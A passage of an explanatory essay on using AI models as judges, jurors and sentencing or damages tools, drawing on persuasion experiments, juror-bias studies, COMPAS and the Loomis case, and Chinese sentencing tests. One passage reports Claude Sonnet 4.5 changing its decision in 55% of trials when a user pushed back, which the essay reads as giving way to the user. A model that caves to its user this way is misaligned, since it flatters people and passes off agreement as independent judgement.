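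Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, each choosing between two arguments by different advocates. Sides were assigned at random, so every advocate would win about half the time if advocacy made no difference. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as how far the win rate is from 50%. If one advocate beats another 75% of the time, the judge's persuadability for that pair is 0.25.

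Every AI judge was persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time against the weakest.

Part of this may be good judging, since a better advocate can find a point that the other missed. To check, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If the stronger advocates had won mainly by finding better points, sharing the points should have reduced their advantage. The advantage shrank in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never by enough to rule out chance. In a separate test, an advocate with the summary beat the same advocate without it in all eight match-ups, mostly by small margins. The legal content therefore matters, but it may explain only a modest part of why some advocates kept winning.

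The order of the arguments also mattered. Suttle and Lillis swapped which party came first in the match-up between the strongest and weakest advocates. This changed the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, in 14% to 17% with GPT-5.1, and in 58% with the small model GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting. The last result suggests that GPT-5-nano had looked like one of the hardest judges to persuade because it couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one and was deciding partly at random. A court that used such a system could at least run every case in both orders and send it to a person whenever the results differed.

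Language models also give inconsistent answers outside argued cases. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* describes research by Chen, who put more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that their answers varied over time and depended heavily on their training data.

Another of the persuasion tests resembles the way a judge might use a chatbot in her office. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first decided a case without hearing any arguments. When it then read an argument for the other side in a new request, it reached a different decision in 11% of trials. When the same argument came as the user's reply to its first decision, it changed its decision in 55%. It seems to have given way to the user more than to the argument. A judge who disagreed with the model's first answer could persuade it to change that answer and then mistake its agreement for an independent second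 opinion.

The main experiment included no human judges, so it doesn't show that models are easier to sway than people. Clients pay leading barristers high fees, which suggests they think skilled advocacy can sway human judges too.

### AI jurors in a sexual-assault trial

Jurors, unlike appeal judges, mostly decide what happened. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) gave three models, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the eight-page transcript of a mock sexual-assault trial. There were 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the report (five, 20 or 35 years). The models gave 2,304 verdicts in all. The human "jurors" came from an earlier study by Fraser and colleagues and were 752 university students, according to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*

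The models put the probability of guilt at 64% on average, slightly above the students' 59%, but they voted to convict only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the students. The models seem to have applied the standard of proof more strictly, since a juror who is 64% sure should acquit. However, the students' estimates varied much more, so more students may have been nearly certain of guilt.

The models were still biased. The odds of a guilty verdict were 58% higher for a White defendant than for a Black one, a bias the students had shared, and 25% higher for the dentist than for the landscaper. But when Sun and colleagues showed o1 two transcripts side by side that differed only in the defendant's job, it rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty. Comparing a model's separate verdicts on matched cases is therefore a better test of bias than asking it directly, which may give the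 opposite answer.

Having five accusers instead of one raised the odds of conviction 18-fold. Similar accusations from several people can be good evidence, so this effect is not clearly a prejudice, but courts often restrict such evidence in case jurors give it too much weight. A shorter delay also led to more convictions, which could be reasonable if memories fade. No similar reason could justify the effect of the defendant's race.

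To explain the race effect, Sun and colleagues asked the models questions such as how ashamed they personally felt of the defendant's behaviour. They concluded that the models partly associated White men with this type of crime and partly judged them more harshly as members of the models' own racial group. The idea that a language model belongs to a racial group is hard to take literally. A model's answers about shame, like its other explanations of itself, are weak evidence of what caused its verdicts.

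### Predicting what particular jurors will think

Lawyers would pay for a reliable way to predict how a jury will react to a piece of evidence. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) began by asking models to invent a realistic US jury. One juror was a 102-year-old marine biologist who also worked as a DJ. Another was Michael Scott, the main character of the television comedy *The Office*, who manages a paper company in Scranton, Pennsylvania.

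They then recruited about 1,200 real adults. Each read about a robbery in which another suspect's confession pointed, more or less directly, to the defendant, and rated from 0 to 10 how much the confession increased their likelihood of finding him guilty. The models received each person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and had to predict that person's rating.

GPT-4.1 missed by 2.52 points on average, Gemini 2.5 by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.36. The people differed from their group's average by 2.03 points, so always answering with that average would have been more accurate than any of the three models. Some models also did worse when simulating people who were poorer, less educated or from ethnic minorities.

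Harrington and Stillwell next trained an open-source model on the participants' answers and report significant gains in accuracy, though they describe this work as early-stage. The improvement makes sense if the commercial models had lacked data on how people react to such confessions. It also means that a good simulator still needs answers from real people first.

Schweitzer and Salerno (2025) compared commercial AI "mock jurors" with human decisions in two cases. Holland & Hart, an American law firm, quotes their conclusion that the predictions vary widely from human decisions and "differ among each other and even within themselves". These tests measure how well a model predicts human decisions, so a model could fail them and still be a sensible juror.

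### The robbery trial in North Carolina

On 24 October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury in a mock trial at the University of North Carolina, described in UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). The defendant, Henry Justus, a Black 17-year-old, had stood near a younger White student while someone else demanded the student's money. The student said that Justus had stared at him menacingly and that he would have tried to run if Justus hadn't been there. Justus said he hadn't moved towards the student and knew nothing of a robbery. The jury had to decide whether Justus had shared the robber's intent or had merely been present.

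Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script, and the organisers fed their words to the models as text. ChatGPT initially leaned towards conviction and Claude towards acquittal, while Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three voted not guilty, on the grounds that the evidence did not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Justus had shared the intent.

The law professor Joseph Kennedy had based the trial on a juvenile case in which he was the defence lawyer. He then revealed that the judge in that case had convicted quickly and that the state's Court of Appeals had upheld the conviction.

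The comparison can't establish whether the models avoided a racial prejudice or missed something any person in the courtroom would have felt. The models were given different testimony from different witnesses, and the man who defended the original case designed their version. They also read a transcript, so they could not see how large Justus was next to the boy or how the boy looked when describing him. The appeal doesn't settle who was right either, because appeal courts generally ask whether the evidence could support a conviction, not whether they would have convicted.

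Matthew Kotzen, the philosopher on the panel after the trial, noticed that some models gave confidence scores of about 0.55 and reported being undecided. If 0.55 meant a 55% chance that Justus was guilty, the right verdict was not guilty. Either the number meant something else or the models were not applying the standard they had been given.

Juries sometimes acquit a person they believe to be guilty because they think the case should never have come to a criminal court. Eisha Jain, who sat on the same panel, doubted that an AI juror would think of doing this. Formalists may not mind, but people who value juries as a check on the government would lose that check, and greater accuracy could not replace it. Kennedy also thinks people should be judged by people, but he pointed out that most defendants accept a plea bargain and never get a jury, so for them the alternative to an AI trial might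 be no trial.

### Agreement with jurors and correctness

A jury's verdict is the right answer to compare a model with when a lawyer wants to predict what a jury will do, but it is only another opinion on whether the defendant did it. Suppose DNA evidence later showed that juries had been right in 90 of 100 trials. A model that agreed with the juries every time would also be right 90 times, because it would repeat their ten mistakes.

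Suppose that another model agrees with the juries in only 90 of the trials. The model is right every time if the ten disagreements are the juries' ten mistakes, but only 80 times if the juries were right in all ten. The rate of agreement is the same in both cases, so a court can't tell from it which kind of model it has.

A model can raise its agreement with people by copying their prejudices, as the models in the sexual-assault study partly did with race. Claude's ratings of the confession were 2.34 points lower than people's on average, which makes Claude a poor predictor of jurors, but they might have been closer to what the law requires. Judges often tell jurors not to use one suspect's confession against another, and a juror who managed to obey would give a very low rating.

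Researchers can measure whether verdicts are correct only if they know what happened. They could film a staged theft, take testimony from witnesses who saw only part of it, and give that testimony to human juries and to models. This would test judgements of fact, but it would not show how much doubt is reasonable or whether a jury should ever acquit someone who is guilty.

### Why three models may be little better than one

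The North Carolina jury was unanimous, but how much more reliable three votes are than one depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each model is right in 80% of cases and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so a majority is right 89.6% of the time.

Models often learn from similar text, however, and a case that misleads one may mislead the others. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe this with a beta-binomial model. It assumes that the chance of a right answer varies from case to case, so that some cases are easy for every juror and others are traps for all of them. With an average accuracy *p* and an error correlation ρ, the chance follows a beta distribution with these parameters:

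s = 1/ρ − 1, α = p × s, β = (1 − p) × s

For *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, this gives s = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The chance that all three models are right is (0.8 × 1.8 × 2.8) / (1 × 2 × 3) = 0.672. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × (0.8 × 1.8 × 0.2) / (1 × 2 × 3) = 0.144. A majority is therefore right about 81.6% of the time, only slightly better than a single model's 80%.

| In 1,000 cases | Majority right | All three right | All three wrong |
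|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 896 | 512 | 8 |
| Error correlation 0.5 | 816 | 672 | 88 |
| Always err together | 800 | 800 | 200 |

As the correlation between the models' errors rises, the models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is correct. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict from three models is wrong about once in 65 times. With a correlation of 0.5, it is wrong more than once in nine times, and a defendant couldn't tell from the votes alone whether the errors were correlated.

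Yang and colleagues measured the correlation in models that grade other models' answers, using human ratings as the right answers. When they asked the same model several times, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.71 for one family of models and above 0.94 for another. Using five votes instead of one raised a small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. The figures may differ for legal cases, but the dental audit found a similar clustering of errors across companies' models.

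Discussion can make the votes on a panel even less independent. ChatGPT changed its vote in North Carolina after reading the other models' arguments. It may have recognised a better argument, or it may have given way to disagreement, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with a user. The organisers could have tested this by recording each model's vote before the discussion and repeating the trial many times with the arguments in different orders. Human jurors' errors are not independent either, because jurors influence each other and can be misled by the same witness. But twelve jurors have more varied backgrounds than three copies of one model, which share the same training.

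## Sentencing recommendations

After a jury convicts someone, a judge still has to choose the punishment, and that choice is even harder to check than the verdict. There is a fact about whether the defendant took part in a robbery, but no fact of that sort makes three years the right sentence for it.

A judge weighs the harm, how much the offender is to blame, whether he is sorry, his circumstances, and the risk that he will offend again. Suppose a man who has been sleeping in his car for a month robs a shop of $300 at knifepoint, then turns himself in the next morning. The shop assistant is so frightened that she quits her job. If the judge gives him three years, nobody can look up later whether that was enough for what he did to her, or whether turning himself in deserved six months off.

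Of the factors weighed in sentencing, only the risk of reoffending can later be checked against records, and those records are incomplete. A man who robbed a shop may rob another without being caught. If he never robs anyone again, researchers can't tell whether prison deterred him or he would have stopped anyway, because they can't observe what he would have done after a shorter sentence.

### Automatic sentences

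One way to make sentences consistent is to ignore everything about the offender except the crime. North Carolina did this in the 1970s, when its law required the death penalty for everyone convicted of first-degree murder. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). Three justices wrote in the lead opinion that a court must be able to consider "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind" before imposing a death sentence. They objected that the law treated convicted people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass".

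The three justices confined this demand to the death penalty. They described individual sentencing for other crimes as enlightened policy that the constitution generally doesn't require, so legislatures have more freedom to fix prison terms. They also pointed out that juries had often refused to convict people of first-degree murder when death was automatic. Automatic death sentences therefore had not produced equal treatment, because some juries avoided them by acquitting.

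The opinion is about what a court must consider, and it assumes that people will do the considering. Read narrowly, it is a stronger objection to a formula with a fixed list of inputs than to a language model, which can read everything in the file, including the month in the car. But the model may not give such a fact the weight it deserves.

### COMPAS and the Loomis case

American courts have used risk scores for years. One of the best known tools is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risks of misconduct before trial, any new offence, and a new violent offence. Probation and parole departments were the first to use such tools, and judges began using them later.

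Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS risk assessment rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

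Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't find out how the program had weighed the facts about him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers attached to the report, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong. This helps a defendant whose report lists an arrest that never happened, but not one whose answers are all correct and whose score depends too heavily on, say, a first arrest at 15.

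The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision outside prison. Reports that include the scores must also warn judges that the weights are secret, that some studies suggest the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk, and that the scores describe groups. For example, a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, which could let them account for unusual facts that the score misses, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

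The court called a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because punishment also has to reflect what the offender deserves for what he has done. That seems right, even if the tool's forecasts were perfect. A frail 80-year-old who poisoned her husband may be very unlikely to kill again, but few people would let her go home.

These limits are easier to write than to follow. Roggensack, in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, a separate opinion by the state's chief justice, insisted that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. It is hard to see how a judge would do one without at least a little of the other. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin observed that, other things being equal, a high score makes the minimum sentence much less likely. The judge in Loomis's case said afterwards that he would have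 given the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted this. (How a displayed score affects judges in practice belongs with the evidence on human review.)

By 2016, Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk assessment at sentencing, and Ohio and Pennsylvania had also provided for such tools. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. Under the First Step Act, a 2018 federal law, risk scores help determine how early federal prisoners can leave, rather than how long a sentence they get.

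### The dispute over error rates

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those rated higher risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| Of those not arrested again, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
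| Of those arrested again, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher-risk score. The makers of COMPAS relied on something closer to the first row. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) quotes them as saying that a given score "translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race". Such a score is calibrated equally for both groups.

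Both sides had their figures broadly right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that the two kinds of fairness conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates and the score is imperfect. An invented example with two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each shows why. In both groups, 60% of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low risk. The labels therefore mean the same thing in each group, but more people in group A are labelled high risk.

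| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 250 |
| High risk and reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| High risk and don't reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| Labelled low risk | 500 | 750 |
| Low risk and reoffend | 100 | 150 |
| Low risk and don't reoffend | 400 | 600 |
| **False positive rate** | 200 of 600 = **33%** | 100 of 700 = **14%** |
| **False negative rate** | 100 of 400 = **25%** | 150 of 300 = **50%** |

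The false positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the score labels high risk. Chouldechova gives the general relation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, and PPV is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. For group A, this is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75 = 0.33. If PPV is the same in both groups but *p* differs, the two groups can't have the same rates for both types of error. In the Broward data she used, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

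A court could force the false positive rates to match, but "low risk" would then mean different things in the two groups. To bring group A's rate down to 14%, the court would have to relabel about 285 of the 500 high-risk people as low risk. At their usual rate, 171 of those 285 would reoffend. People labeled low risk would then have a 35% chance of reoffending in group A and a 20% chance in group B, and a judge who took the label at face value would underestimate the risk in group A.

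An unprejudiced judge who sorted defendants by instinct, with the same accuracy for each label, would produce the same gap in false positive rates. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the makers of COMPAS treated Black defendants unfairly, and *Fairness in machine learning* argues against using equal false positive rates as the test of fairness.

But the gap still matters if the label leads to a harsher penalty. Suppose a "high" label adds 12 months to a sentence. Among people who would never have reoffended, those in group A would serve an extra four months on average, compared with 1.7 months in group B. If the label led to a place on a drug treatment programme instead, many of them might welcome the mistake. So it makes more sense to judge the fairness of each use of a score than the fairness of the score itself.

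The figures for *p* may also be misleading because they count arrests. If two people sell the same drugs but the police patrol only one of their streets, only the person on that street will appear to have reoffended. A score trained on arrests can be well calibrated and still reflect where the police patrolled. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

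A less famous result may count more against using COMPAS to set punishment. Only 20% of the people it flagged as at risk of violence were arrested for a violent crime within two years. At that rate, a judge who gave everyone with that flag extra prison time would lengthen the sentences of four people who would not have been arrested for a violent crime in that period for each one who would.

### Changing one detail in a Chinese judgment

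A language model can recommend a sentence after reading the whole case file. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant details affect that recommendation. They took 1,100 real Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time. The 65 details they varied had 161 possible values in total, which gave 177,100 versions of the cases. They then asked 16 models to recommend sentences, showing them each version separately so that the models couldn't compare versions.

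Some details were personal, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity, education, wealth or sexual orientation, or the victim's age. Others concerned procedure, including the judge's age, the level of the court and whether it broadcast the trial online. None should have affected the sentence. The researchers left out crimes where a detail might be legally relevant, such as the defendant's job in a bribery case.

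The researchers measured inconsistency as the share of judgments in which the model's answer changed when the detail did. The paper gives two averages, one over 15% and the other about 18%, even though the researchers had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. Models can give different answers to the same request, so not every change was a response to the detail, but a defendant might still object that his sentence depended on chance.

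Bias means the changes lean in one direction, such as longer sentences for poorer defendants. Hu and colleagues estimated each detail's effect on the length of the prison term while holding the case constant, making 96 such comparisons per model. At a 10% significance threshold, about ten would look significant by chance alone. Fourteen of the 15 models in the main analysis had more significant results than chance would produce. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age did in only one.

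When sex affected the recommended sentence, the models generally treated women more leniently. When household registration did, people registered in the countryside tended to get longer sentences than city residents. Earlier research had found both patterns in human courts. Sexual orientation also affected some models' recommendations, but Chinese judgments rarely mention it, so the models must have picked up some of their biases from other sources.

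The level of the court was among the details on which the models showed the most bias, though they may have been making a sensible inference. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so anyone guessing a sentence from limited facts would guess a harsher one for a higher court. A judge doesn't need that clue because she knows the facts of the crime. The models seem to have been predicting what sentence a court would give, when the researchers wanted them to decide what sentence it should give.

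Their predictions weren't good either. On average, the recommended sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can't be off by more than 100%, so many of the recommendations must have been far too long.

Most of the models were small or medium-sized and didn't reason step by step, so these results probably understate what the best current systems can do. But a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was no fairer, and among the 16 models, newer and larger ones weren't significantly less biased than older and smaller ones. This is a reason to test each new model for bias before a court uses it, even if it is much better in other ways.

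### What a model learns from past sentences

Hu and colleagues also found that the models whose sentences were closest to the real ones tended to be more biased. This can happen when the real sentences are themselves biased. Suppose judges have been giving 24 months to urban defendants and 30 months to rural defendants for the same theft. A fair model that recommends 27 months for everyone would differ from the real sentence by three months each time, while a model that has learned the disparity would match it exactly. Any training that rewards matching past sentences will therefore favour the unfair model. Removing the defendant's registration from the file may not help if his job or address reveals it.

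In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a system in roughly this way. They rewarded it for placing a case in the same band of prison terms as the real court had, and for identifying the relevant factors, such as a confession. The second reward is an improvement because it encourages good reasons as well as agreement with the court, but it does not address disparities in the courts' sentences.

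In one of their examples, a man named Deng cheated someone out of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own some timber. National law sets three to ten years for fraud involving a "huge" amount, but guidance from a provincial court determines that 50,000 yuan is "huge". Deng had confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness, and the court sentenced him to three years. The task is hard because a model has to know the local threshold and also judge how much the forgiveness should reduce the sentence.

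Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model from 2025 since overtaken by newer ones, chose the right one of ten sentencing bands in 37% to 38% of cases. A much older kind of program, which only counts words but had trained on tens of thousands of past cases, got 33% right on one set of cases and 42% on the other. Letting a small version of Qwen3 search statutes, guidelines and precedents raised its accuracy on the first set from 23% to 29%. Since the word-counting program has no experience of prison either, these results suggest that the models lacked information about Chinese sentencing practice.

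Some of the remaining error probably comes from differences between judges. If Chinese judges differ even half as much as the American federal judges who read the same extortion file, no system could predict most sentences exactly, and one that came close would have to learn each judge's habits. Such a system would be useful to a defence lawyer deciding whether to advise a guilty plea, but in court it would recommend different sentences for the same defendant depending on which judge was sitting.

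### A dead man's forgiveness

Human judges can also give weight to something they should have disregarded. In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a confrontation at a traffic light in Arizona, and a jury later convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother delivered a script she had written. The script identified the likeness as an AI recreation, described it as a true representation of who Pelkey had been, and included a message to Horcasitas professing a belief in forgiveness.

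Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the response of the judge, Todd Lang: "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness genuine and remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey asking for the maximum sentence. Then he imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, the longest term available. The prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven. (He let Horcasitas serve a shorter sentence for endangerment at the same time, so the total was less than prosecutors wanted, according to Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*.)

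On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence. Horcasitas's lawyers hadn't objected at the hearing, so the court could overturn the sentence only for a fundamental error, and it found one. It accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video, but objected that the rest presented his sister's idea of what he would have said as his own words, which "erases the interpretive distance" between the two. The judge had been told that AI made the video, but the court wrote that no disclaimer could solve this problem.

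Wales wanted the video to have an emotional effect, and told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she meant to sway the judge. She asked whether that isn't what people want human connection to be. She also said Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, though the passages in the court's opinion refer to it several times. She is prepared to read the same words aloud herself at the new hearing, before the same judge.

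The case is good evidence that a judge can feel sympathy for something he knows isn't real. It is much less clear how that sympathy affected the sentence. A message of forgiveness would normally lead to a shorter sentence, but Horcasitas got the longest one available. Perhaps the video made the dead man more vivid and his death seem worse, or perhaps Lang would have chosen ten and a half years anyway. The appeal court said the video had played a part in the sentence, but it couldn't tell exactly how.

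The video would have had no effect on a sentence set by a points formula with no entry for forgiveness. It might have influenced a language model, since skilled advocacy can sway AI judges too. Excluding every appeal to feeling would be a mistake anyway, because the compassionate factors in *Woodson* reach a court through such appeals. The Arizona court objected to an unreliable source of feeling, without telling judges to set all feeling aside.

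Lang's error was also unusually easy to find because, unlike the judges in the war-crimes experiment, he described his reaction in open court.

### Where the risks come from

Most of the faults in these sentencing tools have little to do with their lack of human experiences such as prison or fear. The effect of rural registration came from text that people wrote, and human judges show the same bias despite a lifetime of experience. A company chose to keep COMPAS secret, and a legislature could require the company to publish the weights. Publishing a language model's weights would help less, since nobody can yet tell from them why it recommended 30 months.

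A fault in a sentencing tool is more serious when the tool is widely used. A judge who is hard on rural defendants affects only the people who come before her, and the judge in the next courtroom may be softer. In 2012, Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its tool for the whole state, so any fault in the formula could affect defendants in every county. Using one formula everywhere also makes a fault easier to find. Researchers could not ask a judge to sentence 177,100 versions of 1,100 defendants, and she would notice what they were doing if they tried.

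Lack of human experience matters most for the parts of a sentencing decision that can't be scored, such as how much weight to give the fact that a man who carried a knife had spent a month living in his car and then gave himself up. A judge who has been cold, ashamed or tempted to run away may see at once why those facts matter. A model can learn from past judgments that surrender usually earns a reduction, and may apply it more evenly than the judge would. But it has fewer judgments to learn from when the mitigating fact is one that few courts have considered. Researchers could test part of this by including such facts in case files without pointing them out, then counting how often judges and models mention them. They would still have no correct answer for how many months each fact should reduce the sentence.

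## Damages recommendations

Once a civil jury finds someone responsible for an injury, it has to decide how much money the injury is worth, much as a judge has to decide how long a sentence should be. Part of that is arithmetic. Suppose the client who lost a leg has $180,000 in medical bills and missed a year's work at $60,000. His economic losses so far are $240,000, and he can prove them with bills and payslips. Future losses involve more guesswork, but an expert can estimate how often he will need a new artificial leg and what each one will cost.

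The rest of the award is noneconomic damages, money for losses without a market price, such as pain, disfigurement or the loss of a parent. Jurors get very little help setting this amount. *Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions*, by Hans, Reed and colleagues, quotes a standard instruction that the sum should be "fair and reasonable, neither inadequate nor excessive". It also quotes a Virginia court that conceded in 1919 that "there are no scales in which to weigh human suffering".

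Medical bills are a poor substitute for such scales. Kritzer, Liu and Vidmar's *An Exploration of "Noneconomic" Damages in Civil Jury Awards* describes Lillian Walters, a 32-year-old mother of four who had a fairly routine thyroid operation that left a large hole in her esophagus. Surgeons eventually built her a new esophagus from part of her colon, but eating hurt, she struggled to keep food down, and she could not lie flat. She had no job outside the home, so her only economic losses were her medical bills, about $59,000. Her lawyer asked for $4 million and the jury awarded $2 million, so her noneconomic damages were about 33 times her economic damages.

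In another of their cases, a two-year-old boy died after a seizure. The medical and funeral costs came to $12,221, so a program that worked only from bills might have recommended less for his death than for a broken wrist. The jury awarded $3.65 million for the loss of his company: $1.5 million to each parent, $250,000 to one sibling and $100,000 to each of the other four. The jurors may have had a good reason to give one sibling more, but no calculation would have given them the figure of $250,000.

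### From a sense of severity to a sum

Hans and colleagues think jurors first decide whether an injury deserves any money, then whether the award should be low, medium or high, and only then look for a number that feels the right size. They may take that number from everyday life or from something they heard at trial, such as the medical bills or a lawyer's request.

Three experiments tested ways of helping people choose a sum for pain and suffering. The participants were 197 students, 476 online workers and another 391 students. Each read about someone with a mild or severe concussion and chose an amount. The injured person's lawyer offered no guidance, a scale of severity in words, a guide in dollars, or both the scale and the guide.

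Participants awarded more for the severe injury even without guidance. Giving them dollar figures made awards for severe injuries vary less in all three experiments, but did not make awards match severity any better. People seem to be fairly good at judging how bad an injury is, but much less sure how much money to award for it.

The argument that judgement needs human experience seems stronger for understanding an injury than for setting the award. Someone who has had months of headaches may grasp more quickly than others what a concussion has done to a person, but she can't work out from her headaches whether the right sum is $200,000 or $400,000.

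### Anchoring, by lawyers and by machines

Anchoring is the tendency for estimates to move toward a number already mentioned. The State Bar of Montana's *Jury Economics* describes a large 2020 study in which mock jurors considered a road accident. Their average award was $10 million lower when the defence proposed $2 million than when it proposed no figure.

Suppose the client's lawyer asks for $20 million for the lost leg, and jurors who hear only that figure award $15 million. If the shift in the study held for this case, a figure from the defence would have this effect:

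| Figures the jurors hear | Predicted award |
|---|---|
| $20 million from the client's lawyer | $15 million |
| $20 million from the client's lawyer, $2 million from the defence | $5 million |

The client has the same injury in both rows, but gets $10 million less in the second because the defence named a number. The $20 million and $15 million figures are invented and the shift comes from a different case, so the example only illustrates how large the effect can be.

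Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award* describes an experiment in which requests for $15 million produced higher awards than requests for $1.5 million, but people reacted badly to requests for $25 million.

Real jurors may be harder to sway. *Damage Anchors on Real Juries* (Diamond, Murphy and colleagues, 2011) studied how juries in 31 actual cases discussed the lawyers' figures. The jurors were critical of these figures, especially requests for pain and suffering, which influenced them less than requests backed by more objective evidence. A shift of $10 million may therefore be more than a lawyer could expect from a real jury.

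If a court showed jurors an AI system's estimate, that number would be an anchor too. One model might estimate $1 million for the leg and another $5 million, so the client's award could depend on which model the court had bought. Telling jurors they could ignore the figure might not help much, because anchors work in experiments even when people consider them irrelevant.

An AI's figure might influence jurors more than a lawyer's. Jurors know that the lawyer wants a large award, while a program seems to have no stake in the outcome, so they may see its output as the kind of objective evidence that Diamond and colleagues found more influential. A program can also produce a precise figure, such as $2,487,300. JD Supra's *Leverage the "Implied Precision Effect" on Damages* describes research on punitive damages in which people assumed that a precise number reflected more knowledge than a round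 one. In an award for pain, the last four digits of such a figure would be meaningless. No published experiment seems to have shown jurors the same sum from a lawyer and from an AI, so the size of any difference is unknown.

### Showing jurors what others received

Some anchors can improve awards. Bavli and Mozer's *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering* reports a large randomised trial in which some mock jurors learned what people had received in comparable cases. This information made awards much less varied and had a comparatively small effect on their size. The reduction in variation outweighed the distortion in size even when the researchers deliberately supplied extreme past awards to simulate a court choosing the wrong cases. The jurors' written explanations suggested that the information may also have made them think more analytically.

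An invented example shows how a small distortion can be worth accepting. Suppose juries give $1 million on average for a certain injury, but a typical award is $600,000 above or below that. Past awards might cut the typical variation to $200,000 while pushing the average up to $1.1 million. A common way to combine the two errors is to square them, add them and take the square root:

√(200,000² + 100,000²) ≈ $224,000

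That is much better than $600,000. However, the calculation treats the juries' average as the right answer. If juries on average award too little for this injury, an amount very close to $1 million can still be unfair. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, whom Bavli and Mozer quote, warned that like cases may be "treated alike in that all involve inappropriate damages awards".

Some legal systems accept this risk. Kritzer and colleagues note that in England trained judicial decision-makers, rather than juries, assess these damages case by case using published guideline figures. An AI recommendation would therefore be less of a change there than in an American court.

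### Colossus

American insurers have used software to value pain since the 1990s. Most injury claims settle without a trial, and a program called Colossus, from Computer Sciences Corporation, suggested what to offer. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) includes an agreement between the insurer Allstate and regulators that explains how the program worked:

1. An adjuster, the employee who handles the claim, entered details of the injury, its treatment and the outlook. Colossus had about 600 injury profiles.
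2. About 10,000 rules turned these details into severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands.
3. A curve turned the points into a range of dollars for general damages, which cover losses such as pain.
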